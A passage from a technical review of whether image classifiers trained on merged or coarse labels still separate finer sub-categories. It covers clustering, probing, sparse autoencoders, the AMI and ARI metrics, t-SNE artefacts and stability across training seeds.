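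An older experiment with a similar network also found little of the original classes. Romanov and Rumshisky (2017), in *Forced to Learn*, merged CIFAR-10 into two groups of five, with airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer in the first. They trained a network adapted from VGG-16 to tell the two groups apart, then ran k-means on a layer of 15 units near the output. They scored the clusters by *adjusted mutual information* (AMI), a measure of agreement between clusters and true labels that is 0 on average for random clusters and 1 for a perfect match. The AMI was 0.194 on test pictures.

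That score means the clusters showed little sign of the ten original classes, because ten equal clusters that matched the two merged groups perfectly but were random within them would score about 0.30. Romanov and Rumshisky observed that the network mostly used two of the units, roughly one for each label. When they added a loss term that penalised similar activation patterns among pictures with the same label, the AMI rose to 0.376.

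Their task was also less demanding than Coarse CIFAR-10. Two groups of five require the network to separate only 25 of the 45 pairs of classes, compared with 40 for Yang and colleagues' five groups of two. The narrow layer, the architecture and the coarser labels could each have contributed to the poor clusters, and the experiment doesn't isolate their effects.

### Networks trained on the same pictures with different labels

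As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a direct replication of the Coarse CIFAR-10 experiment. The closest recent work, *Investigating hierarchical grouping in CNNs with data-driven superclass construction* (Lapamnuaypol and Jin'no, 2026), compared convolutional networks trained on broad and on fine labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It used t-SNE and *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which scores two representations as similar if the same pictures are alike in both.

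As measured by CKA, networks trained on the same pictures with different labels were similar throughout the first half of their layers. This suggests that the choice of labels mainly affects the later layers, which fits the idea that a classifier starts from distinctions in the pictures and its labels reshape them near the output. But CKA gives most weight to the largest differences among pictures, so two layers can score as similar and still differ in how well they separate bicycles from motorcycles.

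On the t-SNE maps for CIFAR-10, pictures formed broad groups in the earlier layers of a trained network and finer ones in deeper layers. Yang and colleagues saw the finer classes first, but over the course of training rather than from layer to layer, so the two results need not conflict. Deer and trucks also don't look alike in any way that could group them in an early layer.

The pattern was less consistent for CIFAR-100, where only some of the official broad classes followed it. Lapamnuaypol and Jin'no take this as a sign that broad classes chosen by people may not match how networks group pictures. They built replacements by repeatedly merging the classes whose representations pointed in the most similar directions. The new broad classes formed more coherent groups on the maps, particularly for VGG16. Some of that improvement is expected, since they chose the groups for being close together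 in a network's representation.

They also found a clearer hierarchy in networks that pass pictures through one layer after another, such as VGG16, than in networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. This can be compatible with Yang and colleagues' result, even though ResNet kept the withheld classes apart in their experiment and VGG did not. Yang and colleagues examined only the last layer, and a network could progress from broad to fine groups across its layers but stop separating the withheld classes at the end.

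## Finding sub-categories by clustering and probing

Researchers who merge known classes know in advance which groups to look for. With a natural class such as automobiles, researchers first have to find the groups and then decide whether they are meaningful. The usual tools are clustering and linear probes, of which only probes need finer labels. *Clusterability* is how well clustering a representation recovers a known set of sub-categories.

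### From activations to named groups

An experimenter starts by choosing a layer. Neural collapse pulls each class together in the last layer, which is otherwise the obvious choice because its activations feed the classifier. Convolutional layers produce a grid of activations, and the final stage of ResNet-50 gives 2,048 numbers at each of 49 positions in the picture. Averaging over the positions gives one list of 2,048 numbers per picture. Clustering the positions separately tends to find parts, such as wheels, instead of kinds of picture.

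The experimenter then runs pictures through the frozen network and records the activations it produces. Pictures from outside the training set are better, because the network may have memorised details of its training pictures.

The activations often need normalising. Suppose two vans give the activations (3, 4) and (6, 8). The second has the same pattern at twice the strength, so the two points are 5 apart. Dividing each vector by its length, 5 for the first and 10 for the second, turns both into (0.6, 0.8), and the distance between them becomes zero. This helps if strength reflects something incidental, such as contrast, but hurts if strength distinguishes the sub-categories.

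Experimenters then cluster each class separately, so that the gaps between classes don't dominate. They either set the number of clusters or use an algorithm that derives it from the data.

Last, someone looks at pictures from each cluster and names what they have in common. It's worth checking for near-copies, like the 163 almost identical cars that Böhm and colleagues found in CIFAR-10. A name such as "vans" is only a guess about why the pictures share a cluster. To test it, the experimenter can assign new pictures to the clusters and ask people to label them without seeing the assignments.

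### Three clustering algorithms

*k-means* looks for k centres that make this cost as small as possible:

cost = Σ_i ‖h_i − c(i)‖²

where h_i is the representation of picture i and c(i) is the centre nearest to it. The algorithm starts from k provisional centres, assigns every picture to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its pictures, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Different starting centres can lead to different clusters. The cost treats all directions alike, so k-means favours compact, round groups, and given 900 sedans and 30 vans, it may split the sedans in two before it isolates the vans.

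*Ward agglomerative clustering* starts with every picture in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. It always picks the merger that least increases the total squared distance of pictures from their cluster's mean. Merging clusters A and B, with n_A and n_B pictures and means μ_A and μ_B, increases that total by

increase = (n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B)) ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

Merging two single pictures a distance of 2 apart therefore adds 2 to the total squared distance between pictures and their cluster means, while merging two clusters of 50 pictures with means the same distance apart adds 100. Ward's method tends to produce compact groups for much the same reason as k-means. It has no random start, so the same activations always give the same clusters, and the mergers form a tree that the experimenter can cut at any number of clusters. However, the algorithm never undoes a bad early merger.

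*Density-based clustering* treats a cluster as a region where pictures lie close together, surrounded by a region where they are sparse. Clusters can have any shape, and the algorithm determines their number from the data. The experimenter must still choose how many neighbours to use when estimating density and how far density must drop between two groups to separate them. If two sub-categories overlap enough to fill the gap between them, the algorithm returns one cluster. This suggests that the sub-categories don't form separate clusters, but they may still be decodable.

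### Purity and adjusted mutual information

If finer labels exist, the experimenter can compare them with the clusters. Suppose an algorithm divides 50 vans and 50 sports cars like this:

| | Vans | Sports cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Cluster B | 5 | 40 | 45 |

*Purity* is the share of pictures whose true label is the most common one in their cluster. The most common label is van in cluster A and sports car in cluster B, so purity is (45 + 40)/100 = 0.85.

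Purity is seriously flawed because it tends to rise as clusters get smaller, whatever they contain. If each of the 100 pictures is its own cluster, every cluster contains only one label and purity is 1, although the algorithm has found no structure.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this. It starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing a picture's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label:

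MI = Σ p(c, l) log( p(c, l) / (p(c) p(l)) )

Here p(c, l) is the share of pictures that are in cluster c and carry label l, while p(c) and p(l) are the shares for the cluster and the label separately. The adjusted version is

AMI = (MI − E) / ( ½(H_c + H_l) − E )

where H_c and H_l are the entropies (the average uncertainty) of the clusters and the labels. E is the mutual information one would expect by chance if the labels were shuffled among the pictures while the cluster sizes stayed the same.

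For the table, using natural logarithms, MI is 0.275, the average of the two entropies is 0.691, and E is about 0.005. The AMI is therefore about 0.39, so a set of clusters can be useful even when its AMI is fairly low.

With 100 single-picture clusters, MI reaches its maximum of 0.693, because each picture's cluster determines its label. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the MI, so E is also 0.693, which makes the numerator and therefore the AMI zero.

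AMI also penalizes splitting groups too finely. Suppose the algorithm returns 20 clusters of five, each containing only vans or only sports cars. Purity is 1, but AMI is only about 0.34, lower than for the two mixed clusters in the table. A low AMI can therefore mean either that the clusters mix sub-categories or that there are many more clusters than labels, so it is safest to compare results with the same number of clusters.

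### Coarse labels from ImageNet

*Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023) uses these scores to compare many networks trained on coarse labels. The images come from BREEDS, a set of benchmarks that groups ImageNet classes into broader ones. It groups classes only if they share some visual information, and it keeps categories of similar specificity, such as dogs and cats, at the same level. WordNet, the usual source of such groupings, sometimes groups classes by abstract meaning, so "umbrella" and "roof" are both kinds of "covering".

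They used three of its datasets, entity-13, living-17 and nonliving-26, whose names give the number of coarse classes. Coarse classes in entity-13 include birds, garments and wheeled vehicles. Nguyen and Kornblith trimmed entity-13 to match the other two, so that each coarse class contained four ImageNet classes. Each dataset had more than 60,000 pictures. They trained the networks on the coarse labels for 400 passes through the data.

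Nguyen and Kornblith normalised the networks' activations on validation pictures and applied Ward's method within each coarse class. They set the number of clusters to four times a factor between 1 and 10, since an ImageNet class may itself contain finer groups. At a factor of 10, the 200 validation pictures in a coarse class, 50 from each of its four ImageNet classes, form 40 clusters with an average of five pictures each. Random groups of five drawn from four equally common classes would have a purity of about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for one large cluster. AMI is therefore essential, although AMI and purity followed very similar trends in all of the paper's experiments.

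On natural coarse classes, AMI was low but above zero throughout the networks. In a preliminary comparison of algorithms, which used unnormalised activations from the layer before the output of VGG-16, purity was between 0.364 and 0.377 with Ward's method and between 0.360 and 0.371 with k-means. Four equal groups formed at random would score about 0.31, so the clusters recovered little of the finer labels.

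They also tried *single linkage*, which merges clusters according to the distance between their closest members, and its purity was about 0.27. Putting three pictures in clusters of their own and the other 197 in a fourth would give a purity of 0.265, so single linkage probably put nearly everything in one cluster.

### Shuffling the hierarchy

Nguyen and Kornblith then assigned the 52 finer classes of entity-13 to its 13 coarse labels at random, still with four per label. A coarse class could now combine, say, a bird with a piece of furniture. AMI rose substantially in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with the largest gains near the end of each network. Randomly reassigning the classes of living-17 had a similar effect.

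Their explanation, which also seemed likely for deer and trucks, is that learning separate features for each finer class may be the simplest solution when the classes share no visible features. ResNet-50's accuracy on the coarse labels fell from 92.2% with the natural grouping to 88.3% with the shuffled one, which is consistent with this explanation and suggests that the shared features had been making the task easier.

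This extends what Yang and colleagues found on CIFAR-100 to larger pictures and a different clustering method. But part of the increase in AMI may not come from training. After shuffling, the algorithm has to separate less similar pictures, which would be easier even with raw pixels or an untrained network. The gains were largest in late layers, which suggests that training contributed, because early layers are closer to the pixels. To estimate how much it contributed, one would need to run the same clustering on an untrained network and compare the two networks on how much AMI rises from the natural to the shuffled grouping.

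### Layers, losses and architectures

Clusterability generally increased with depth, but it varied considerably even between layers in the same block of ResNet-50. In most cases it also fluctuated within each layer during training. The exception was shuffled entity-13, where AMI in most layers of VGG-16 changed little after the first quarter of training, while the fully connected layers near the output continued to improve. Measuring a single layer at a single point in training can therefore give a misleading result, especially for natural classes.

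The layer where the clusters best matched the finer labels depended on the architecture. It was at the end of the network in ResNet-50 and was the first of three fully connected layers in VGG-16. The third of these layers produces the output, so the best match in VGG-16 came one layer before the last-layer representation.

Nguyen and Kornblith's experiment shows that a VGG network can form clusters matching withheld labels, and that the last layer is not the best place to look for them. This qualifies the claim that VGG lacks fine structure, which rests on the heat maps that Yang and colleagues drew for the last layer of a VGG trained on Coarse CIFAR-10. The experiment doesn't show that those heat maps were wrong, because it used a different version of VGG and different pictures.

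Nguyen and Kornblith added normalisation layers to VGG-16 to see what caused the difference between the architectures. Unlike the original VGG-16, ResNet-50 has batch normalisation, which rescales each activation using its mean and spread across a batch of pictures. Adding it to VGG-16 increased AMI in the intermediate layers, especially with the shuffled hierarchy. Layer normalisation, which uses the activations of one picture at a time, had a smaller effect. With batch normalisation, the network's highest AMI stayed the same but occurred in an earlier layer. Nguyen and Kornblith call these patterns "somewhat perplexing" and don't explain them.

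They also trained a *vision transformer*, which divides a picture into square patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them. Its best AMI was lower than ResNet-50's on both versions of entity-13, and lower than VGG-16's on the shuffled version. It was also the least accurate of the three on the coarse labels, reaching 81.3% on natural entity-13, compared with 86.3% for VGG-16 and 92.2% for ResNet-50. Vision transformers usually need much more training data than these datasets provide, so its lower AMI may be due more to poor training than to the architecture.

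In ResNet-50, replacing cross-entropy with a squared-error loss left AMI much the same through most of the network but reduced it in the last few layers. Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that squared error fits the training classes too closely. A loss that pulls each labelled class together more strongly may leave less room for groups inside it.

### Clustering unfamiliar pictures

The same networks can also cluster pictures from datasets they never trained on. Nguyen and Kornblith tested this on five kinds of flower, 21 types of land use seen from above, 37 breeds of cat and dog, and 196 models of car. Networks trained only on ImageNet or parts of it recovered much of the class structure in every dataset except the cars, even where the new pictures had little in common with the training pictures.

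Training on the fine labels instead of the coarse ones generally improved purity only a little, except on the pets, where several of the breeds were among the fine training classes. So features learned from coarse labels can group unfamiliar pictures nearly as well as features learned from fine labels, unless the new task depends on distinctions that the fine labels taught.

### Density peaks in ResNet-152

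Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, used a density method that doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance. The work predates 2025, since Doimo's thesis is dated 2022 and *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) had already described how the main density peaks in ResNet-152 form.

The method estimates the density around picture i from the distance r_i to its 30th-nearest neighbour:

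ρ_i = k / (N ω_d r_iᵈ)

Here k is 30, N is the number of pictures, and ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius one in d dimensions. The important choice is d. A layer may have 100,000 activations, but they vary together, so the pictures lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, typically 10 to 100. Doimo estimates this smaller number and uses it as d.

A picture is a peak if its density is higher than that of all its neighbours and it isn't in the neighbourhood of any denser picture. Every other picture joins the cluster of its nearest denser neighbour. The method then merges a peak into the one next to it if the density on the boundary between them is too close to the peak's own density, since the difference could be due to chance in the sampling. With the settings Doimo used, a peak stays separate only if it is about five times as dense as the boundary. In 20 dimensions, a fivefold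 difference in density corresponds to a difference of only about 9% in the distance to the 30th neighbour.

Doimo applied this to 90,000 pictures from 300 ImageNet classes. The raw pixels formed two large clusters, roughly light pictures and dark ones, which had merged into one by layer 34 of ResNet-152. Two large clusters appeared again at layer 97, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artefacts, and at layer 142 they still held 97% of the pictures. These clusters then split quickly into smaller groups. At layer 145, beach wagons, convertibles and minivans shared a cluster, as did Samoyeds, keeshonds and chows. By the output, most peaks each corresponded to a single class.

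The network was trained on ImageNet's fine classes, which label convertibles and minivans separately, so these clusters are not sub-categories whose labels were withheld. The experiment therefore shows how a network moves from broad groups to the classes it was taught. It also shows that the method can find groups at several levels without being given the number of groups.

Another of Doimo's results may come closer to showing sub-categories. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the method found about 605 clusters for the 300 classes. More than 12,000 pictures were in clusters of 50 to 200 pictures, where the most common class made up about 86% on average. Each class had 300 pictures, so most of these clusters must be parts of classes. They might separate poses or backgrounds, or they might be arbitrary fragments. Doimo reports how many clusters there are and how well they match the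 classes, but not how clusters within the same class differ.

This vision transformer's clusters also matched the labelled classes about as well as ResNet-152's did on the adjusted Rand index (ARI), another agreement score that corrects for chance. That is further reason to doubt that vision transformers cluster poorly in general.

### Why a probe can succeed where clustering fails

A linear probe computes a score for each sub-category from the representation h, as Ah + b. Training adjusts A and b on pictures with known sub-category labels, usually with the same cross-entropy loss as the original classifier. The probe can therefore give a large weight to a direction that separates vans from sports cars and ignore the rest. Clustering uses no labels, so it can't weight directions by how well they separate known sub-categories.

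Suppose the representation has two directions. Along the first, vans average −1 and sports cars +1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. The second reflects brightness, which is unrelated to vehicle type and has a standard deviation of 5. A probe could use the first direction to tell the vehicles apart with nearly 100% accuracy. But k-means with two clusters would split the pictures into bright and dark, because that lowers the average squared distance to the cluster center by about 16, while splitting them by vehicle type lowers it by only 1. The AMI between the clusters and the vehicle types would therefore be near zero.

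Nguyen and Kornblith compared clustering and probing on each layer of ResNet-50. Probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, while the clustering scores, AMI and purity, rose and fell. This fits the example, because a layer that amplified an irrelevant difference could spoil the clusters without removing the information a probe uses.

Doimo reports an even larger gap in ResNet-152. A probe for the 300 classes improved at a nearly constant rate from layer to layer, but the density peaks showed almost no relation to those classes until after layer 142. In AlexNet, the density clusters at the output had an ARI of only 0.05 with the classes, although the network chose the correct class out of 1,000 for 56.5% of pictures. Classes can thus often be decoded without forming matching clusters, even when the network was trained to recognise them, and there is little reason to expect withheld sub-categories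 to match clusters any better.

The two measures can rank networks differently. Nguyen and Kornblith used networks trained on ImageNet with nine different losses and forms of regularisation to cluster the four unfamiliar datasets. Earlier work had found that plain cross-entropy gave the most useful features for linear classifiers on new tasks, but dropout, label smoothing and a sigmoid version of the loss could all do better for clustering, particularly on the pet dataset. One possible reason is that these methods make groups tighter while discarding detail that a probe could have used.

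Experimenters should use a probe to test whether a network contains information about vans, but they have to start with something like clustering to discover a sub-category that nobody has labelled.

### Sparse autoencoders

A fixed partition puts each picture in exactly one cluster, but a van can also be red and seen from the front. A *sparse autoencoder* allows for this by describing each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Its encoder turns the activations x into a longer list z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

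z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training penalises both the error in x̂ and the average size of the entries in z, so most entries are zero for any one picture. An entry that is positive for vans and zero for other automobiles would be a van detector. No one has to specify the number of sub-categories in advance.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features to ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, after fine-tuning the network to recognise 70 families of aircraft. Each picture provided 49 lists of 768 activations, one list per position. Sharma ranked the features by how strongly they responded to their top 50 patches and looked for what those patches had in common.

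Several features responded mainly to recognisable parts, such as the struts between biplane wings or the windows on business jets. One feature mostly marked rear landing gear, and all 50 of its top patches came from Boeing 737s, though some showed the engine region instead. Blurring the area around a feature's patch lowered the score for the correct aircraft by 4.5 on average, compared with 1.1 for a random area, so the features marked relevant regions. Setting a feature to zero throughout the picture lowered the score by only about 0.1.

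These features correspond to aircraft parts more often than to kinds of aircraft, as one would expect from analysing each position separately. The dataset also has labels for the variants within each family. The classifier was trained only on families, so these could have served as withheld labels, but Sharma doesn't compare the features with them.

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) compares whole pictures using the features of sparse autoencoders trained on ten dog breeds. It selects the pictures whose sets of active features overlap most with those of a chosen picture. With ordinary features, the six closest pictures showed the same breed. With the features that the paper proposes, they also consistently showed the same head position. This suggests that sparse features can capture pose within a breed, but it is a qualitative example rather than a measurement across many pictures.

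Sparse features may also not correspond to anything real in the network. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder they tested explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. Sharma's autoencoder explained 99.8% of the variance in the aircraft activations, but this test shows that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the features. It also suggests that an autoencoder could easily miss a rare sub-category.

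Korznikov and colleagues then froze parts of autoencoders at random values and trained the rest on activations from language models. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, close to the 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a related problem when the network itself is random. Neither result concerns image classifiers, but both show that a feature with an obvious name may not reflect anything the network learned.

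### Baselines that a claim needs

Raw pixels and an untrained network are the baselines for telling which structure training created and which it only preserved. Doimo found light and dark clusters in the raw pixels, so training isn't needed to explain a similar split in a later layer.

The untrained network is the stricter baseline, because convolution and pooling rearrange the pixels even when the weights are random. Before training, the output of ResNet-152 already had 57 density peaks, and 67% of the pictures were in clusters of more than 10,000 pictures. After 90 passes through the data, there were 394 peaks, and the clusters' ARI with the 300 classes had risen to 0.45. Since the untrained network also had peaks, the evidence of learning was that the clusters matched the classes more closely as training went on.

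The number of peaks also depended on the method. Doimo found four peaks in the raw pixels with 30 neighbours for every picture, and 49 when the number of neighbours varied with the data. A comparison between trained and untrained networks is only fair if both use the same settings.

Experimenters need to test probes with shuffled labels. Suppose they have pictures of 100 vans and 100 sports cars, each with a last-layer representation of 512 numbers. With so many numbers and so few pictures, a linear probe can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if "van" and "sports car" were assigned at random. Experimenters therefore have to measure accuracy on pictures that the probe did not train on, where it should fall to about 50% with shuffled labels. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the test. For example, the training and test sets may contain near-copies of the same picture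 that received the same label.

AMI already includes a comparison with shuffled labels through the term E. For a natural class without finer labels, an experimenter might instead shuffle the activations, redistributing the values of each of the 512 numbers at random among the pictures. This keeps the range of every activation but breaks the relations between them. If the clusters in the real data are no tighter than those in the shuffled data, there is little reason to believe in them. Passing this test is weaker evidence for the clusters than failing it is against them, because a smooth gradient, such as a continuous loop of car poses, also creates relations between activations.

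## Whether the same sub-categories appear again

Suppose a clustering algorithm finds a group of vans among the automobiles, and neither the raw pixels nor an untrained network gives the same group. The group could still be an accident of one training run, one sample of pictures or one choice of settings. To find out whether it would appear again, the experimenter has to change these one at a time and compare the resulting groups.

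### Four things to change

| What changes | What stays the same | What it means if the groups change |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of pictures | Network and algorithm | The groups depend on which pictures were in the sample |
| The seed | Pictures, labels and algorithm | The groups may belong to one training run |
| The algorithm or the number of clusters | The activations | The method may have imposed the groups |
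| The input, slightly | Network and cluster centres | Pictures lie near a border, or the groups follow something incidental, such as position in the frame |

Retraining makes sense as a late test because it takes a lot of compute and because a failure to find the same groups again is hard to interpret alone. If the groups change when the experimenter clusters a different half of the pictures using the same network, they will probably also change between two networks, even if both have learned the same thing.

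Passing all four tests isn't proof of a meaningful sub-category either. The 163 nearly identical cars in CIFAR-10 would probably pass every one.

### The adjusted Rand index

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 2 in the next. The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) avoids this problem by comparing runs based on whether both put the same pairs of pictures together.

Let n_ij be the number of pictures that are in cluster i of one run and cluster j of the other. Let a_i and b_j be the sizes of those clusters, and n the total number of pictures. A set of m pictures contains pairs(m) = m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Then

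S = Σ_ij pairs(n_ij),  A = Σ_i pairs(a_i),  B = Σ_j pairs(b_j),  E = A·B / pairs(n)

ARI = (S − E) / ( ½(A + B) − E )

S is the number of pairs that both runs put in the same cluster, and E is the value of S expected by chance for clusters of these sizes. The ARI is 1 for identical groupings and 0 on average for unrelated ones, though it can be slightly negative.

Suppose 100 cars include 25 in each combination of van or sedan and front or side view. One run splits them into vans and sedans, and another splits them into front and side views. Each cluster in one run shares 25 cars with each cluster in the other, so S = 4 × 300 = 1,200. Both runs have two clusters of 50, so A = B = 2,450, and E = 2,450² / 4,950 ≈ 1,212.6. The ARI is (1,200 − 1,212.6) / (2,450 − 1,212.6), or about −0.01.

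A person looking at either run would find two coherent groups, but the ARI between the runs is as low as it would be for random groups. A low ARI therefore shows only that the second run did not reproduce the first run's groups, which may still be meaningful.

A low ARI can also arise when both runs make the same split but do it imperfectly. Suppose both divide a large, evenly mixed set of cars into vans and sedans, and each puts 85% of the cars in the right group, with independent errors. For two equal groups and many pictures, the formula simplifies to

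ARI = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of pictures on which the two groupings agree. Against the true types, p is 0.85 and each run scores 0.49. The runs agree with each other when both are right or both are wrong, so p is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and the ARI is only 0.24. The same holds with more than two groups if the groups are equally large and the errors are spread evenly: the ARI between runs is the product of their scores against the truth.

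### Three seeds, similar scores, different groups

In 2023, Nguyen and Kornblith tested whether the same sub-categories appear again when networks are retrained on coarse ImageNet labels with a different seed. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with three seeds each and clustered every layer within each coarse class. For each architecture, the three curves of AMI with the withheld labels across layers were nearly identical. From these scores alone, an experimenter might well conclude that the networks had found the same groups.

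The same sub-categories did not appear again with a different seed. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between seeds was low in most layers, so pictures that shared a cluster in one run were often in different clusters in the next. Ward's method has no random start, so the differences must come from the networks. The method could still amplify small differences, because it never undoes an early merger.

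In VGG-16 with natural coarse classes, agreement tended to be highest in the first convolutional layer. That layer works directly on the pixels, and networks trained from different seeds probably learn similar responses to edges and colours there. Its groups are repeatable, but training may contribute little to them. ResNet-50 had relatively high agreement near both its start and its end.

Agreement between seeds rose with the shuffled hierarchy, in which unrelated classes share a coarse label. The rise was largest in late layers, and agreement was highest in the layers whose clusters best matched the withheld labels.

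The two illustrations suggest different explanations for the low agreement on natural classes. The seeds may split the classes by different attributes, such as vehicle type and viewpoint. If type were the withheld label, the run that split by type would have an AMI of 1 and the run that split by viewpoint an AMI of about 0, so the three curves would be unlikely to coincide. But the published curves presumably average over classes, so they could still coincide if one seed split cars by type and birds by pose while another did the reverse. They could also coincide if every seed split by attributes unrelated to the ImageNet labels.

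Independent errors explain the whole pattern more simply. Every seed would match the withheld labels about equally well, so the AMI curves would coincide, but the seeds would agree much less with each other. When seeds match the labels almost perfectly, as they can for unrelated classes, they make few errors and so must mostly agree. Yang and colleagues recovered the original classes in Coarse CIFAR-10 with over 93% accuracy. If a second seed also reached 93%, the two would agree on at least 86% of pictures, giving an ARI of at least about 0.52 within each merged pair.

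For natural classes, seeds with independent errors would show almost no agreement with each other. If each run's clusters matched the withheld labels with an ARI of 0.1, two runs would have an ARI of 0.01 (0.1 × 0.1) with each other. A clearly higher ARI would mean that the seeds share groups that the ImageNet labels don't describe, such as poses or backgrounds. Nguyen and Kornblith plot agreement between seeds but don't compare it with this product, and they don't report how well one network agrees with itself on two samples of pictures, so their experiment shows that the groups differ between seeds but not why.

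As of October 2026, no one appears to have repeated the measurement on withheld sub-categories. For natural classes, the experiment is fairly strong evidence that the clusters in a single network do not reliably show how networks in general divide a class.

### Maps and layouts from repeated training

The evidence from t-SimCNE, the label-free map of CIFAR-10, seems more encouraging. Böhm and colleagues trained it with three seeds. The arrangement of the clusters differed, but they found the maps qualitatively "very similar", and the accuracy of the neighbour vote varied by only about 0.4 percentage points.

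Neither observation shows that the same sailboats or red cars group together each time. Böhm and colleagues judged the maps by eye, and the ten coloured classes are the most visible feature. The neighbour vote measures agreement with the ten labels, so it could be stable while the groups within a class change, like AMI in the ImageNet experiment. Elsewhere in the paper, they used a clustering-based ARI to compare how well different maps separate the classes. Computing that ARI between seeds, within each class, would show whether the same groups appear again.

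The groups can also stay the same while their layout changes. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 more than once, with only two numbers in the last representation. Two of the runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run, and between the automobiles and the horses in the other. The mean canonical correlation between the two representations, which would be 1 if a linear transformation turned one into the other, was only 0.55.

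Nielsen and colleagues also prove that two classifiers can have an arbitrarily small cross-entropy loss without being close to linear transformations of each other. Whole clusters can change places because, once a network is confident of the right class, the order of the unlikely classes barely affects the loss. But if every truck is still grouped with the other trucks, the ARI is 1 wherever their cluster has moved. The low correlation is therefore evidence of a different geometry, but we can't tell from it whether the groups changed. Using only two dimensions also crowds the classes in a way that a normal ResNet-18, with 512 dimensions, could avoid. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

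### Splits where there are no groups

A clustering algorithm can produce convincing groups from data that has none. k-means, for example, returns as many clusters as the experimenter requests. If the pictures form one bell curve along a single direction, splitting them in the middle reduces the total squared distance to their cluster's centre by 64%. That looks like a large improvement, but the pictures are densest where the algorithm splits them.

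No direction is better than any other for cutting a round cloud, so small changes in the sample determine where k-means cuts. If two runs each cut a round, flat cloud in half at a random angle, their ARI is (1 − 2θ/π)², where θ is the angle between the cuts, and the average ARI is 1/3. In a cloud with hundreds of equally wide directions, two random cuts are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the ARI is near zero.

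An elongated cloud, however, is cut across its long axis by k-means every time, so the ARI between samples is close to 1 even though there is still no gap. A class of cars that ranges smoothly from low to tall could therefore give repeatable "low" and "tall" groups.

t-SNE can also draw gaps that are much wider than those in the data. It starts by turning distances into a probability that picture j is a neighbour of picture i:

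P(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

Here d_ij is the distance between pictures i and j, and σ_i depends on how crowded the area around picture i is. If every squared distance grows by the same amount C, the numerator and each term in the denominator shrink by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ_i²). This factor cancels, so the probabilities and the map stay the same.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. They measure separation by the *silhouette score*, (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Suppose pictures are 1 apart within a group and 3 apart between groups, which gives a score of 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76 and lowers the score to 0.004, but the t-SNE map stays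 the same.

Bergam and colleagues prove that data with arbitrarily weak separation by this score can produce a perfectly clustered map. They also moved 200 equally spaced points, changing squared distances by roughly 1%, and got very different maps depending on how they moved the points.

A t-SNE cluster can still reflect real structure. When pictures scatter at random along hundreds of irrelevant directions, this adds roughly the same constant to every squared distance between them. The groups can still be far apart along the few directions that matter, as in the earlier example of deer and trucks whose means were 22 standard deviations apart. The silhouette score would be low despite that separation, but t-SNE would show it. The constructions are also deliberate, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens with image classifiers.

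Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) prove in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE recovers clusters if they are well separated to begin with. But t-SNE can also miss clusters. When Bergam and colleagues added a single point at the overall mean of high-dimensional data with two clusters, the two clusters disappeared from the map. This is another reason not to conclude much from the featureless t-SNE map that Böhm and colleagues drew for a label-trained ResNet.

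Running k-means on a t-SNE map combines the two problems, because k-means tends to split the data along any gap t-SNE produces. Yang and colleagues did this, but they could compare the result with withheld labels. Someone looking for new sub-categories should also cluster the activations and check that the groups agree.

### Resampling and null tests

In *Clustering stability*, von Luxburg (2010) reviews the idea that a good clustering should reappear in new samples of the same data. One of the methods she describes adapts easily to a class such as automobiles:

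1. Divide the pictures at random into two halves and run k-means on each half separately.
2. Assign every picture in the second half to the nearest centre from the first half.
3. Use the ARI to compare these assignments with the clusters that k-means found in the second half.
4. Repeat with many random divisions and average the results.

A related score, *prediction strength*, uses the same design. For each cluster in the second half, it measures the share of image pairs that the centres from the first half also keep together, and it reports the lowest share. This makes it more sensitive than the ARI to rare sub-categories. If a class has 900 sedans and 30 vans, the ARI depends mostly on the sedans, but prediction strength would be low if the first half's centres split the van cluster. However, halving the data leaves only about 15 vans in each half, which could be too few to form a cluster.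 Changing the sample too little is also a problem, because nearly identical data will give nearly identical clusters, and their agreement then shows little.

Von Luxburg's introductory example has the same structure as the 100 cars. Four equal clusters lie at the corners of a square, and an algorithm told to find two clusters sometimes splits them horizontally and sometimes vertically. The result is stable when the algorithm looks for four. If runs alternate between grouping the cars by vehicle type and by viewpoint, an experimenter should therefore try more clusters before rejecting the groups.

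Some theory supports choosing the number of clusters this way. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (Bubeck, Meila and von Luxburg, 2009) describes a proof that, for data from two bell-shaped clusters, k-means is stable when set to find two clusters and unstable when set to find three.

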